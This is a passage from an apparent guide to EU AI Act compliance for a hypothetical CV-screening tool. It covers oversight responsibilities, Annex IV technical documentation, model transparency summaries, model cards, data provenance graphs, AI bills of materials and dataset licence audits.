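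When the employer becomes the provider, the original provider loses that status for the system but still has to cooperate. Under the 2026 amendment, this includes supplying sufficient technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving targeted access for testing. The duty to cooperate does not apply if the original provider clearly specified that nobody was to turn its system into a high-risk one. An employer that ranks CVs with a chatbot whose terms forbid it could therefore have all the duties of a provider but no right under this rule to the documents it needs to meet them.

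The screening firm gets its own access to the host's records through the written agreement that Article 25(4) requires. The AI Office may publish voluntary model terms for these agreements. Switching to a free, downloadable model would not remove the need for one, because the exemption for open-source components excludes general-purpose models. Besides notice of version changes, the firm could ask for the following terms, in which the periods are only illustrative:

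| Contract with | Term | What the firm could then establish |
|---|---|---|
| Model's host | Exact version identifier in every response | Which model scored the applicant |
| Model's host | Old and new versions available together for 60 days | Whether changing the model shifts the scores |
| Model's host | Change records and known failures within ten working days of a request | Whether the model changed between the test and the score |
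| Employer | Notice of every threshold change | Which cut-off applied in March |
| Employer | Logs kept for 12 months, with copies for complaints | Whether a recruiter opened her application |

These rights should outlast the contract, since a complaint may arrive after the firm has changed hosts. Because the Act protects trade secrets, a host is more likely to agree to terms like these, which cover what changed and when, than to a demand to see how the model works.

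### What practitioners report

People who work with AI describe these divisions as unclear. *Trust and Transparency in AI* (McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 15 professionals in Ireland and the UK, whose employers ranged from a firm with 10 to 50 staff to one with more than 100,000. Ten of the 15 said lines of responsibility needed to be clearer, and ten said they had to take suppliers' compliance on blind faith. Participants felt that even a site visit could not fully establish whether a supplier's governance was trustworthy. This is a reason to prefer contracts that require suppliers to send records routinely over contracts that only grant a right to inspect.

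Some interviewees described departments that did not want responsibility for AI compliance, especially its paperwork, and thought another department should take it. Three interviewees mentioned AI councils or steering committees. A committee can get lawyers and engineers talking, but it should not appear in the "answers for it" column, because each member can say the others were responsible.

The researchers recruited participants through their own professional networks and interviewed no machine-learning engineers. The counts show how many participants raised a theme, so they don't measure the share of companies with the problem.

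*Mapping and Mitigating the Pains of Responsible Artificial Intelligence Implementation* (Viganò, Hauser and colleagues, 2025), a Swiss study, found much the same. It drew on interviews with nine professionals in responsible-AI roles and two academic advisers between June and September 2024, followed by a workshop with four academics and nine people from six companies. Responsibility was usually spread across legal, IT and digital responsibility teams, with little involvement from top management. Finding the person responsible and the budget was one of the three main structural problems.

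The most frequent complaint was about money. Companies often had no dedicated budget or underestimated the work. One interviewee said that a business manager eager to finish a project might try to get around the checks, which is a good reason to design release approvals so that managers cannot skip them. Several interviewees worked for consultancies or a compliance provider, so they may have seen more troubled projects than most and may have had a commercial interest in describing them.

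Both studies document confusion about ownership, but neither tested whether naming an owner leads to better decisions, so the case for the matrix is still based mainly on common sense.

### Specifying what an overseer can do

A matrix can also assign a job to someone who has no means of doing it. *Towards Requirements Engineering for GenAI-Enabled Software* (Mao, Keung and colleagues, 2025) calls a mismatch between assigned responsibility and actual control a "responsibility gap" and proposes a method for finding such gaps while engineers are still writing the requirements.

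The analyst first classifies the system by how often people can intervene and how much of its reasoning they can see, which gives four patterns. The analyst then classifies the people by their authority and how they take part, which gives five common roles, including operator, reviewer and auditor. A table lists a likely gap for each of the 20 combinations of pattern and role, and the analyst turns the relevant gaps into requirements for the software or the person.

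Nominally, the CV tool fits the "review and approve" pattern, in which the model produces a score with an explanation and a recruiter decides. According to the table, such a reviewer may depend on partial or unreliable evidence from the model. For applications that score below 60, the tool is closer to "autonomous generation", where the reviewer formally approves results they have no authority to modify. One resulting requirement could be that the software adds a random sample of low-scoring applications to the recruiters' queue, and another that recruiters judge them before seeing the score.

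Mao and colleagues tested the method on 24 people, 17 of them computer science students. Each participant wrote oversight requirements for two medical documentation tools, using an ordinary goal-based method for one and the new method for the other. Two experts then rated the requirements from 1 to 5 without knowing which method had produced them.

| Quality rated by the experts | Ordinary method | New method |
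|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 3.67 | 4.46 |
| Links between gaps, roles and requirements | 3.67 | 4.46 |
| Completeness | 3.63 | 3.67 |
| Feasibility | 3.75 | 3.96 |
| Traceability of the reasoning process | 3.79 | 3.71 |

The new method produced clearly better-linked requirements but did not make the reasoning behind them easier to follow. The drop in process traceability amounts to about two rating points across all 24 participants, so it is better read as no improvement than as harm. Participants thought the method made their reasoning more traceable. Mao and colleagues suggest that it guided participants' thinking but that they left some steps out of what they submitted, partly because the method has more steps and two of them run in parallel. The instructions may also not have stressed recording the links.

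The gains are less certain than they appear in the table. The study swapped the two scenarios between groups, but everyone used the ordinary method first, so some of the improvement could have come from practice. The participants also worked alone for under an hour on invented cases, with no pressure from managers or deadlines.

### The reviewer who takes the blame

Naming a reviewer can make accountability worse if the organisation blames that person for a system they could not control. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that organisations can shift liability for AI errors to designated reviewers even when the documentation is transparent, and that their method does not address this.

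The screening tool could easily produce such a scapegoat. Suppose the employer names four recruiters to oversee it. Even if each spent 150 hours a month reviewing applications, they would have only 54 seconds for each of the 40,000. A manager could still truthfully say that the rejected applicant's case was under human oversight.

The usual reply is that people given the role must also be given the authority, time and information to do it. Article 26(2) of the AI Act partly addresses this by requiring deployers to give overseers the necessary competence, training, authority and support. But according to IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, teams point to an organisational chart and assume that is enough. A chart shows who reports to whom, but not whether, for example, a recruiter may overrule an AI system's score.

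The article does not mention time or information, although "support" could cover both. Measure 8.2 of the code of practice is more explicit for model developers. It requires them to provide staff, money, computing power and access to information and knowledge to the people responsible for risk. Signatories must also protect whistleblowers, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. A recruiter who objects to a tool that her manager bought could benefit from similar protection.

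The employer could write these conditions into the role. Recruiters could overrule any score without asking permission, and doing so would not count against them in any performance target. Each month they would read 400 randomly chosen applications that scored below the threshold. The employer would set aside about 33 hours for this, at five minutes per application. If the tool had wrongly marked down 2% of the low-scoring applicants, the sample would contain about eight of them. That should be enough to reveal a problem, though not to find everyone it affected. The recruiters would then answer for how well they read those 400 applications, which they control.

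Even a well-supported reviewer would miss some faults. If the tool took three points off everyone with a gap in employment, each score might look reasonable by itself, and only a test on hundreds of paired CVs would reveal the pattern. It would be unfair to hold a recruiter responsible for missing it. The head of product should answer for releasing that version. If no recruiter opened the applicant's CV because it scored below 60, the head of recruitment should answer for the threshold and the decision to leave low-scoring applications unread.

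## Writing the technical documentation and keeping it current

An inspector can judge the head of product's reasons for releasing the version that scored the applicant only if somebody wrote them down. Under the AI Act, those reasons belong in the technical documentation, the file that describes a system's purpose, design, data, testing and changes. The European Commission's *Article 11* requires the file to be clear and complete enough for an authority to assess whether the system complies. The inspector has never seen the tool and may open the file years after the people who wrote it have left.

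### What Annex IV requires

The minimum contents are in the European Commission's *Annex IV*, which has nine points. The screening firm, which may use the simplified form for small companies, could divide the work like this:

| Point | Contents | Who has the facts | When they disappear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. General description | Intended purpose, version and its relation to earlier ones, software and hardware, user interface, instructions for use | Head of product; platform engineer | When the next release replaces the screens and settings |
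| 2(a)–(c). Development and design | Development steps, outside models and tools, key choices with reasons, trade-offs, architecture, computing resources | Engineers; head of product | Within weeks, as people forget the discussion |
| 2(d). Data | Origin, selection, labelling, cleaning | Data engineer | When someone cleans or copies the files |
| 2(e). Human oversight | Measures recruiters need, including help with interpreting scores | Head of product, with the employer | When the people who watched recruiters use the tool move on |
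| 2(f). Planned changes | Changes the firm has assessed in advance, such as a range of thresholds | Head of product | After the conformity assessment, when it is too late to call them planned |
| 2(g). Testing | Test data, metrics, possible discrimination, test logs, dated and signed reports | Test lead | When the host withdraws the model version |
| 2(h). Cybersecurity | Protective measures | Platform engineer | When the configuration changes |
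| 3. Functioning and limits | Accuracy overall and for particular groups, foreseeable unintended outcomes, input requirements | Test lead; customer support | When support staff close the complaints |
| 4. Metrics | Why they suit this system | Test lead | Once the results come in |
| 5. Risk management | How the firm finds and reduces risks | Head of product; company lawyer | When a risk workshop ends without minutes |
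| 6. Changes | Relevant changes over the system's life | Platform engineer | At every release that nobody records |
| 7. Standards | Harmonised standards applied, or the solutions used instead | Company lawyer | The titles stay public, but the reasons for other solutions do not |
| 8. Declaration | Copy of the EU declaration of conformity | Managing director | Rarely, if the firm files the signed copy |
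| 9. Monitoring after sale | How the firm evaluates performance in use, with its plan | Head of product | When a new plan overwrites the old one |

Point 2(b) covers key design choices "including the rationale and assumptions made". The reasons for a choice are the hardest facts to recover later, because the code contains only the option that was chosen. Suppose the firm first sorted applicants into three bands, saw that recruiters never opened the lowest band, and switched to a score from 0 to 100. If no one recorded why, an engineer might bring the bands back two years later because they look simpler.

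Point 4 also needs to be written early. If one applicant in ten is suitable, a tool that rejected everyone would be right 90% of the time, so overall accuracy would be a poor metric. The share of suitable applicants who score below the threshold is more informative. The test lead should record the reason for choosing that metric before running the test, as with the pass mark.

Annex IV requires each item only "as applicable", so the firm can leave out the photographs it would need for a physical product. It should still write "not applicable, software only" under that item, since a blank could also mean that somebody forgot to fill it in.

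### Keeping the file for ten years

The ten-year rule in *Article 18* covers the technical and quality-system documents, the declaration of conformity, and any decisions by outside assessors. Each member state must decide how these documents stay available if the provider goes bankrupt or closes, which is a real possibility for a firm of 60 people.

The ten years start when the system is placed on the market, but that date is open to argument. Osborne Clarke's copy of the amended Act defines placing on the market as *first* making a system available in the EU. On a literal reading, if the firm first sold its tool in January 2028, the period would end in January 2038, even if a new customer had signed up in December 2037. Counting ten years from the last sale of each release costs little more and avoids an argument about whether a later release was a new system.

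Keeping the file current can also conflict with the need to trace past decisions. Suppose the tool scores the applicant in March, the firm rewrites its file in June, and she complains in September. The file will be up to date, but it will no longer describe the version of the tool that scored her. The firm should therefore save a read-only copy of the file with each release and make changes only in the copy for the next release. Monthly releases would produce 120 copies in ten years, which is manageable if each is labelled with its release number.

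The copies must also remain readable. A link to a testing service stops working once the firm cancels its subscription, so the test lead should export the reports. The test logs in point 2(g) are part of the file, so the ten-year rule applies to them, but it does not apply to the logs the tool generates in use.

### What the model's host has to document

The company hosting the language model has its own duties under the European Commission's *Article 53*, which requires providers of general-purpose models to adopt a copyright policy and write three documents, each for a different reader. *Annex XI* and *Annex XII* list what two of these documents must contain.

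| Document | Reader | Main contents |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation (Annex XI) | AI Office and national authorities, on request | Architecture, design choices, origin and amount of data, checks for bias, computing power, energy use; for models with systemic risk, also evaluation results and adversarial testing |
| Information for integrators (Annex XII) | Firms building on the model | Intended tasks, acceptable uses, release date, architecture, input and output limits, type and origin of data |
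| Summary of training content | The public, especially people whose work or data the provider may have used | Public and private datasets, crawled websites, user data, synthetic data, removal of illegal content |

The screening firm gets the second document, and Annex XII does not list test results among its required contents. But Article 53 requires the information to give integrators a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations and enable them to comply with the Act. The firm can cite that clause to ask for more, although the host may withhold trade secrets. If the host refuses, the firm should record the request and the missing information in the file.

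Providers of free, open-source models do not have to write the first two documents unless their model has systemic risk, but they must still publish the public summary. A firm that switches to such a model may lose information that its own file relied on.

Providers have been slow to publish those summaries. The Commission issued a template in July 2025, and enforcement began in August 2026 (models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027). In *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) report finding four summaries and one similar document in a January 2026 search. They found no summaries from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI.

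By early December 2026, AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, an audit that uses the same method, had found 80 summaries and graded 64 of them. The lab could not find summaries for another 46 models that it thinks need one. The method uses 242 questions to give each summary one grade for transparency and another for usefulness to people trying to exercise their rights. All 17 graded summaries from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta received a D+ for usefulness. The Swiss AI Initiative, a much smaller developer, received an A+ for both of its summaries.

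A low grade does not prove a breach, because the method treats optional fields as compulsory. But some of the gaps are hard to excuse. In *Enforcement day is here!* (August 2026), the lab noted that the template includes a question about which web domains a provider crawled, and that no provider had named specific websites. Most named Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, without giving the version.

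If the screening firm took its test CVs from a public website, the model may have seen them in training, and the results would then look better than they should. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found that none of 13 companies adequately disclosed how much training data overlapped with test data.

The index, whose latest edition came out in December 2025, scores companies on 100 indicators of public disclosure. The average score was about 40, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 37 of 2023. Companies disclosed least about training data, computing power, and how people use their models and with what effects. Scores fell partly because the test became harder. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) describes new indicators and stricter standards for several of them. The companies in the sample also changed. But all six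 companies for which Wan and colleagues list a change from 2024 scored lower, with drops ranging from 2 points for Amazon to 37 for Mistral, and some companies stopped disclosing information they had published before.

IBM scored 95, so commercial secrecy does not make disclosure impossible. But four of its Granite models are on AI Accountability Lab's list of missing summaries, so a company can evidently publish a lot without producing the document the law requires.

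### Model cards, datasheets and system cards

Many engineers already use documentation formats that are older than the Act. A model card, which Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2019, summarises a trained model in nine sections. A datasheet does something similar for a dataset. A system card covers a model together with its safeguards, and large developers often publish one when they release a new model.

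| Format | What it records | Written for | What an Annex IV file needs as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model card | Version, intended and out-of-scope uses, metrics, data, results by group, ethical considerations | People choosing a model | Reasons for the system's design, signed test reports, oversight, risk management, changes |
| Datasheet | A dataset's origin, collection, make-up and suitable uses | People who may train or test on the data | Everything about the system around the data |
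| System card | Safety tests, safeguards, known risks | Customers, researchers and the public | Full test logs, instructions for use, declaration of conformity, monitoring plan |

Annex IV mentions datasheets, so the firm can put a good one straight into its file. The host's model card is less useful because it describes the language model and not the screening tool, so the firm still has to document its own instructions, scores and thresholds.

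Researchers can study model cards in bulk because Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, labels each model's description a "model card". Bhat, Coursey and colleagues (2022), in *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation*, checked 132 documents from Hugging Face, GitHub and companies for 22 kinds of information. Eighteen kinds were each missing from more than half of the documents, and only 32% described uses to avoid. The Hugging Face cards held about as much information as GitHub descriptions that never mentioned model cards, so Hugging Face's guidance and training material had apparently made little difference.

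In a much larger analysis in 2024, Liang and colleagues examined 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face. According to Blankvoort and colleagues, only 44.2% of models had a card. *MetaGAI* (2026) reports that the evaluation and limitations sections were often missing or incomplete.

More recent samples look better in some areas. In *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025), over 90% of 100 Hugging Face cards covered architecture and metrics and roughly 60% covered out-of-scope uses, but only about 20% covered interpretability, or how people can understand why the model gives its outputs. *Learning From the Best* (2026) found information on intended use, limitations, risks or misuse in 12 of 18 popular cards. The 32% and 60% figures do not establish a rise because the studies chose their cards differently and used different criteria.

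Across Hugging Face as a whole, documentation still has large gaps. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) scored 97,940 machine-readable component lists generated from models on the site. The average score was 54 out of 100, and model-card documentation was one of the weakest parts. The clearer change since 2024 is legal. Providers of general-purpose models must now publish some of this information whether or not they write a model card.

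### When to write it

Companies seem to document responsible-AI work more routinely than they used to. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn et al., 2026) reviews 161 studies of practitioners published up to August 2025. In the studies up to 2022, this documentation was often missing. Later studies describe standard procedures and specialist staff, and for some practitioners good documentation counts towards performance targets.

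The remaining complaints are about unclear ownership, models that change faster than anyone can describe them, and documentation that turns into a compliance exercise. Most of the 161 studies relied on interviews, so they are better evidence of what practitioners experience than of whether their files are accurate.

A firm can write the file at the end of development, at fixed points along the way, or partly by machine. If it waits until the end, the design has settled, so nobody wastes time describing features that the team later drops, and a single author can make the whole file consistent. Article 11 allows this as long as the author finishes before the first sale. But the author has to rely on colleagues' memories for the reasons behind design decisions, usually with a launch date approaching. Development also never really ends for a product built on a hosted model, because the host will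 eventually replace the model.

Fixed gates stop work until certain entries exist. The screening firm could refuse to start building before the reasons for the design are in the file, to accept test CVs without a datasheet, or to release a version without a signed test report. People then write entries while they still remember the details, and a missing entry has an immediate consequence. The drawbacks are delay and the temptation to write anything that will pass the gate. A reviewer can discourage that by picking one claim at each gate and tracing it to the record that should support it.

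A script can also generate parts of the file at each release by copying version numbers, settings and test results from the code and from an experiment tracker, which records the settings and outcome of every run. This avoids copying errors and takes almost no staff time once the script works. However, the script cannot supply reasons that nobody recorded, and if it breaks, it may keep inserting outdated figures.

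The screening firm would probably do best to generate the facts, write the reasons at gates, and have one person read the whole file before release. This recommendation is based on what each method can capture, because there is little experimental evidence. Deng and colleagues counted only two controlled experiments among the 161 studies they reviewed.

Bhat and colleagues tested prompting with a tool that displays the sections of a model card beside the notebook in which a data scientist writes code. In a lab study with 16 participants, data scientists who had the tool thought more deliberately about ethics and the context in which people would use the model. The result is promising, but a lab session cannot show whether people keep responding to the prompts after many releases. Together with the poor record of Hugging Face's guidance, the result suggests that prompts work better during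 development than on the page where someone uploads a finished model.

### Drafting with language models

Language models can write much of the text, and their errors are fairly predictable. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (Toma, Grewal and Bezemer, 2026) tested two tools on 48 long, popular model cards. One tool rearranged existing cards into a standard template, and the other wrote new cards from the files developers published with each model, including any research paper.

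The rearranging tool left out a median of 4.5% of facts. It invented or misread something in 147 of 1,440 subsections. These errors were most common in the sections on intended users and ethics, each of which had errors in 15 of the 48 cards. In ten cards, the tool filled the ethics section with the template's instructions to the author instead of the findings.

Toma and colleagues consider such additions vague and easy to correct, which is reasonable for a public model card. The additions are more serious in a regulatory file, because the provider is responsible for its contents and can be fined for giving authorities misleading information. An invented sentence about safeguards is also harder to spot than an invented accuracy figure, because there is no number to compare it with.

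Of the 48 newly written cards, 26 were fully correct, and the others typically had one inaccurate subsection. A jury of language models produced these figures using only the files each card cited, and the researchers did not check the reported errors by hand. The rearranging tool used Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, which is much less capable than the models of late 2026, so current tools should make fewer mistakes.

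Better models will not make up for missing sources. Research papers had the greatest influence on the quality of the new cards, and configuration files had hardly any. The screening firm has no research paper about its tool. The closest equivalents are design notes and test reports, which people would have to write first. The firm could then let a model draft the file, provided that every sentence cites a record and any entry without one stays blank. The named owner of each entry should check it against the cited record before signing.

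### One entry, vague and then checkable

Point 3 of Annex IV covers accuracy for the people on whom the firm intends the system to be used. A hurried author might write that "the tool has undergone extensive testing and scores applicants accurately and fairly". Nobody could prove that wrong, because it names no version, test or group. Here is an entry that somebody could check:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
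| Version | Release 4.2, with the host's model version of 10 January 2028 and screening instructions, version 7 |
| Test | 1,000 English-language CVs that two recruiters had independently judged suitable; run on 14 February 2028 |
| Overall result | 40 CVs (4.0%) scored below 60, and 15 (1.5%) scored below 50 |
| Result by group | Below 60: 12 of 250 CVs with an employment gap of at least 14 months (4.8%), and 28 of 750 without one (3.7%) |
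| Limits | The true difference between the groups could be as large as four percentage points; no CVs in other languages |
| Reason for the metric | A suitable applicant below the threshold may lose an interview, and no later step reliably catches the error |
| Record | Test report TR-112, signed by the test lead on 15 February 2028, in the release folder |
| Next test | Before any change to the model, the instructions or the processing of CVs |

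This entry makes the tool look worse than the vague one does, but an inspector can open the report, recount the CVs and repeat the test. It also helps the head of product decide whether to run a larger test before release. The difference between the groups could be chance or a real disadvantage, and a sample four times as large would roughly halve the uncertainty. If they release the tool without the larger test, the file should record why.

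### Signs of a stale file

Files go out of date even when every entry was correct at first. Some signs are visible without any knowledge of the system:

- A metric has no version or date. Even among the 48 cards that Toma and colleagues chose for their length and popularity, 18 gave no date for the model and five gave no version.
- The newest version in the file is older than the newest one in the logs.
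- The change history lists five releases, but the release folder contains 14.
- The text promises tests for a month that has already passed, or refers to "the latest model".
- An entry's owner has left the firm.
- The host has withdrawn the model that the file describes.
- The file and the instructions for use give different purposes or thresholds.
- Two editions are identical except for the date on the cover.

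The firm should update the file whenever there is a release, a notice from the host, a new test set, a serious complaint or a customer's request to use the tool for a different kind of job, because an annual review could leave a model change undocumented for months. Once a quarter, the test lead can also pick ten entries at random and ask a colleague from another team to trace each one to its record. If the colleague can't trace two or more of them, the firm should check the rest of the file before the next release.

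## Tracking where data and models came from

The technical documentation has to state where the firm's data came from, and the answer changes whenever somebody merges, cleans or relabels a file. So far the screening firm has only written instructions for the host's model, so it could argue that the Act's data rules apply only to its test CVs. If it fine-tuned the model on old CVs for a later release, that argument would no longer work, and the firm would have to explain the origin of every CV it trained on.

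### Provenance as a graph

A list of sources would not be enough, because it leaves out which source went into which version. Engineers therefore record provenance as a graph, a set of points joined by arrows. A standard vocabulary for this comes from W3C's *PROV-DM* (2013), a data model from the World Wide Web Consortium, which sets standards for the web. It has three types of point:

- An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a dataset or a model.
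- An activity happens over a period of time and uses or produces entities, as a training run does.
- An agent bears some responsibility for an entity or an activity. It can be a person, an organisation or a piece of software.

If an engineer overwrites the same file of CVs every month, its "fixed aspects" change, so one filename refers to several entities and "trained on the CV file" doesn't identify which version was used. Each version needs its own node in the graph, preferably with its hash.

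The arrows record that a training run *used* a dataset and *generated* a model, and that the model was therefore *derived* from the dataset. Engineers can write these statements in code with prov, a Python library, but a small graph also fits in a table. Here the firm has three versions of its training data (D1 to D3), two fine-tuned models (M1 and M2) and one evaluation set (E1).

| Entity | Activity | Derived from | Agents |
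|---|---|---|---|
| D1: 8,000 CVs | Cleaning and labelling | A recruitment agency's file | Data engineer; labelling contractor |
| D2: 11,000 CVs | Merging | D1; 3,000 CVs from a job board | Data engineer |
| Synthetic file: 2,000 invented CVs | Generation with a language model | 50 CVs from E1, which the engineer gave the model as examples | Data engineer |
| D3: 10,000 CVs | Merging | D1; synthetic file | Data engineer |
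| M1 | Fine-tuning | Host's model; D2 | Machine-learning engineer |
| M2 | Further fine-tuning | M1; D3 | Machine-learning engineer |
| E1: 1,000 CVs | Selection by two recruiters | Employer's archive | Test lead |

### Withdrawn sources and leaked tests

Suppose the job board tells the firm to stop using its CVs. To find the affected models, an engineer starts at the job board and follows the derivations forwards. They lead to D2, then M1, then M2, which started from M1's weights (the numbers a model learns in training). The firm has to review both models.

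M2 is easy to miss because its own training file, D3, contains nothing from the job board. Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues (2025) point out in *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* that a model implicitly inherits its ancestors' training data. Deleting the 3,000 CVs from D2 would not remove what M1 and M2 learned from them. The safest remedy would be to withdraw both models and fine-tune the host's original model on D1.

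The engineer can also use the graph to check whether test data leaked into training, by tracing each model back to its sources. M1 leads back to the agency, the job board and the host's model, but not to E1. M2 leads back through D3 and the synthetic file to 50 CVs in E1. A search for identical CVs would probably miss this leak, since the language model rewrote its examples. The test lead should drop those 50 CVs before using E1 to test M2, or collect a new set.

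Following every arrow can also raise false alarms. Suppose the script that cleaned D1 opened E1 to check for duplicates and found none. The cleaning activity used E1 and generated D1, so a search that follows every arrow would report a leak into both models. W3C warns that use and generation are necessary for derivation but don't prove it. PROV has no rule for deciding which uses amount to derivation, so a person has to decide. It is safer to follow every use and have somebody dismiss the false alarms than to search only the derivations that somebody remembered to declare.

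This graph also tracks whole files, not individual people. An applicant may have sent her CV to both the agency and the employer, which would put her in both D1 and E1 with no arrow between them. The test lead still needs to compare the contents of the two files.

### How tools capture the graph

Engineers rarely keep such a graph up to date by hand. Data versioning tools record which files went into and came out of each step. With DVC, a free data versioning tool, an engineer lists each step's command, inputs, settings and outputs. After a run, DVC writes a lock file with the command, the settings, and a hash for each listed input and output, according to the project documentation on Mintlify. One step's output can be the next step's input, as DVC's *Defining Pipelines* explains, so the lock files together form a graph.

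DVC relies on the engineer to list each step's files, though. Its documentation advises that code should read and write only the listed files, but a script that opens another file will still run. If the engineer forgot to list E1 as an input to the step that generates the synthetic CVs, the graph would not show the leak into M2.

Experiment trackers record individual training runs. MLflow, a widely used one, records each run's start and end time, source file, settings and results. One line of code turns on automatic logging, which captures the metrics, the settings (including defaults the engineer never typed), the format of inputs and outputs, the model files and, where applicable, the dataset. Someone still has to check that logging is on, because some platforms don't always enable it by default. For example, Databricks, a cloud platform that includes MLflow, does not enable it automatically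 on its serverless machines.

OpenLineage is an open standard for tracking data through scheduled pipelines. When a job starts or finishes, the scheduling or processing software sends an event naming the job, the run, and the datasets it read and wrote. Integrations for common tools such as Airflow and Spark send these events without extra code in each job. A script run on an engineer's laptop sends no events unless someone adds code to do so.

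| Tool | Records automatically, once set up | A person must still enter |
|---|---|---|
| DVC | Hashes of the listed inputs and outputs, command, settings | Which files the step really reads; where outside files came from |
| MLflow | Metrics, settings, model files, times | Why the team ran the experiment; which dataset version it used, if the tool cannot detect it |
| OpenLineage | Jobs, runs, datasets read and written | Events from unsupported tools; the meaning of each dataset |
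| All three | | Permission to use the data, its original purpose, who labelled it, what the team excluded and why |

Automatic logging will also capture little if the fine-tuning code runs on the host's servers instead of the firm's. The firm would then have to record the host's job number, the hash of the file it uploaded, and the identifier of the model it got back.

*Record-Keeping*, a guide to the AI Act for engineers, links these tools to Article 12(2)(a), which concerns logs that help identify risky situations. It suggests using experiment tracking to find the training data and using run numbers to reconstruct how a team produced a model. A training record is useful for showing what went into the model version named in the log of the applicant's score, but it cannot replace that log.

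### AI bills of materials

The employer doesn't need the firm's whole graph, but it may want to know what is in the release it bought. An AI bill of materials is a machine-readable list of the models, datasets and software that make up an AI system. The idea began in manufacturing and spread to software, where companies use similar lists to find which products contain a component with a newly discovered flaw.

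The two dominant formats are SPDX and CycloneDX. SPDX, from the Linux Foundation, is an international standard that companies often choose for tracking licences and origins. CycloneDX, from the security organisation OWASP, is more common for managing vulnerabilities and automated checks. Both can describe models and datasets. SPDX 3.0 also has relationships for "trained on" and "tested on", so a firm can export part of its provenance graph directly.

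*Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (Rajbahadur, Gallaba and colleagues, 2025) describes how volunteers wrote the AI parts of SPDX 3.0. A working group formed in 2021 and held weekly meetings open to anyone. By May 2024 it had held 82 meetings with 92 participants, only 20 of whom had come more than six times. The group considered 103 possible fields and kept 36. It made only a few of them compulsory, because it preferred a short list that people would fill in over a complete one. SPDX 3.0 came out in April 2024 after a year of public consultation.

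The researchers, several of whom had helped to write the standard, tested it in four ways, one of which (the interviews) came before its release:

| Test | Result | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with laws and ethical standards | Covered 13 of 14 items in the AI Act's rules on registration and real-world testing | Annex IV asks for much more than these 14 items |
| Comparison with eight studies of industry needs | Covered all 46 requirements | The team extracted the requirements itself |
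| Interviews with ten practitioners, 2022 to mid-2023 | Covered everything they asked for except configuration and deployment | Small sample, from personal networks |
| Trial at a multinational software company, June to September 2024 | Could fill every field in the company's ethics and legal checklists | One company |

The lack of configuration fields, which the group proposed adding in SPDX 3.1, is a serious gap for the screening firm. Its tool's behaviour depends heavily on its instructions and settings, so two very different releases would look the same in a list that included only the host's model. Until the format has suitable fields, the firm can list its instructions as a separate file with its own hash.

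The interviews are now dated, but they help explain why the group wanted a standard. Practitioners described their tracing of AI systems as ad hoc and inadequate. An engineer at a start-up said that the company usually put off documentation, and that the engineer then spent a lot of time explaining things nobody had written down.

These tests mainly show that SPDX has fields for the information, which someone still has to supply. In the company trial, web scraping and outside databases could fill only 40% of the fields for third-party models. A larger study, *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, July 2026), generated the 97,940 component lists whose average score was 54 out of 100. It used OWASP's generator, which reads a model's public page and files and writes a list in CycloneDX format.

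The generator also calculates the score. It awards up to 20 points for the file's basic structure, 20 for metadata, 20 for the model's identity and licence, 30 for model-card information, and 10 for links. Within each category, points depend on the share of fields present, and the generator then deducts a percentage if important fields are missing. The average list would have earned about 57 points before deductions, including 20 for structural fields that the generator always fills in and under six for model-card information.

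| Information | Share of lists that include it |
|---|---|
| Licence | 73% |
| Training or other datasets | 39% |
| Technical limitations | 17% |
| Research paper | 14% |
| Safety risk assessment | 10% |
| A meaningful description | 0.2% |

Almost every list had something in the description field, but only 211 had more than a placeholder. A customer who checks only whether the fields are filled in would miss this.

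The generator probably caused some of the gaps. None of the 97,940 lists included an intended use, although model cards often describe one. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that the generator's extraction rules may affect which fields appear. The results are therefore better evidence of what a customer would get from this tool than of what developers have written down.

Generating the list during training avoids the need to recover the facts afterwards. *AIBoMGen* (2026) does this on a platform that runs the training itself, records the inputs and outputs, and signs the resulting list. Developers can use only pre-approved training workflows, because arbitrary code could falsify the record, and the prototype supports just a few tasks in one software library, TensorFlow. The platform would not help the screening firm, which cannot install anything on its host's servers.

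### What licence audits have found

The licence field is one of the most often filled in, but the label can be wrong. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (Mahari, Chen and colleagues, 2023) traced more than 1,800 text datasets back to their creators. Over 70% of the licences on popular hosting sites were unspecified. Of the Hugging Face licences analysed, 66% were in a different category of permitted use from the one the creator had chosen, often a more permissive one. The team cut the unspecified share to 30% by checking original papers and repositories, which showed that much of the missing information existed but had not been copied along with the data.

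Audits from 2026 suggest that the problem persists and spreads to products. In *Don't Trust the Label*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2026) followed 232,270 chains from dataset to model to application and found that 62.3% included at least one item with no declared licence. For example, the popular text-comparison model all-MiniLM-L6-v2 has a permissive licence and appears in 1,656 applications, but nine of its 21 declared training datasets have no licence, and three require derivatives to keep the same licence terms.

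Licence restrictions also tend to disappear along the chain. Where every item in the chain had a licence, permissive terms reached the application 95.1% of the time, while each type of restrictive licence did so less than 7% of the time. This does not prove that most of these applications break the law, because it is still disputed when a dataset's licence binds a model trained on it. The 62.3% is also not a share of products, since a famous dataset can appear in thousands of chains. The top 10% of unlicensed datasets accounted for 89.5% of the cases in which a licensed model came from an unlicensed dataset, so clearing up the rights to a few well-known datasets would fix much of the problem.

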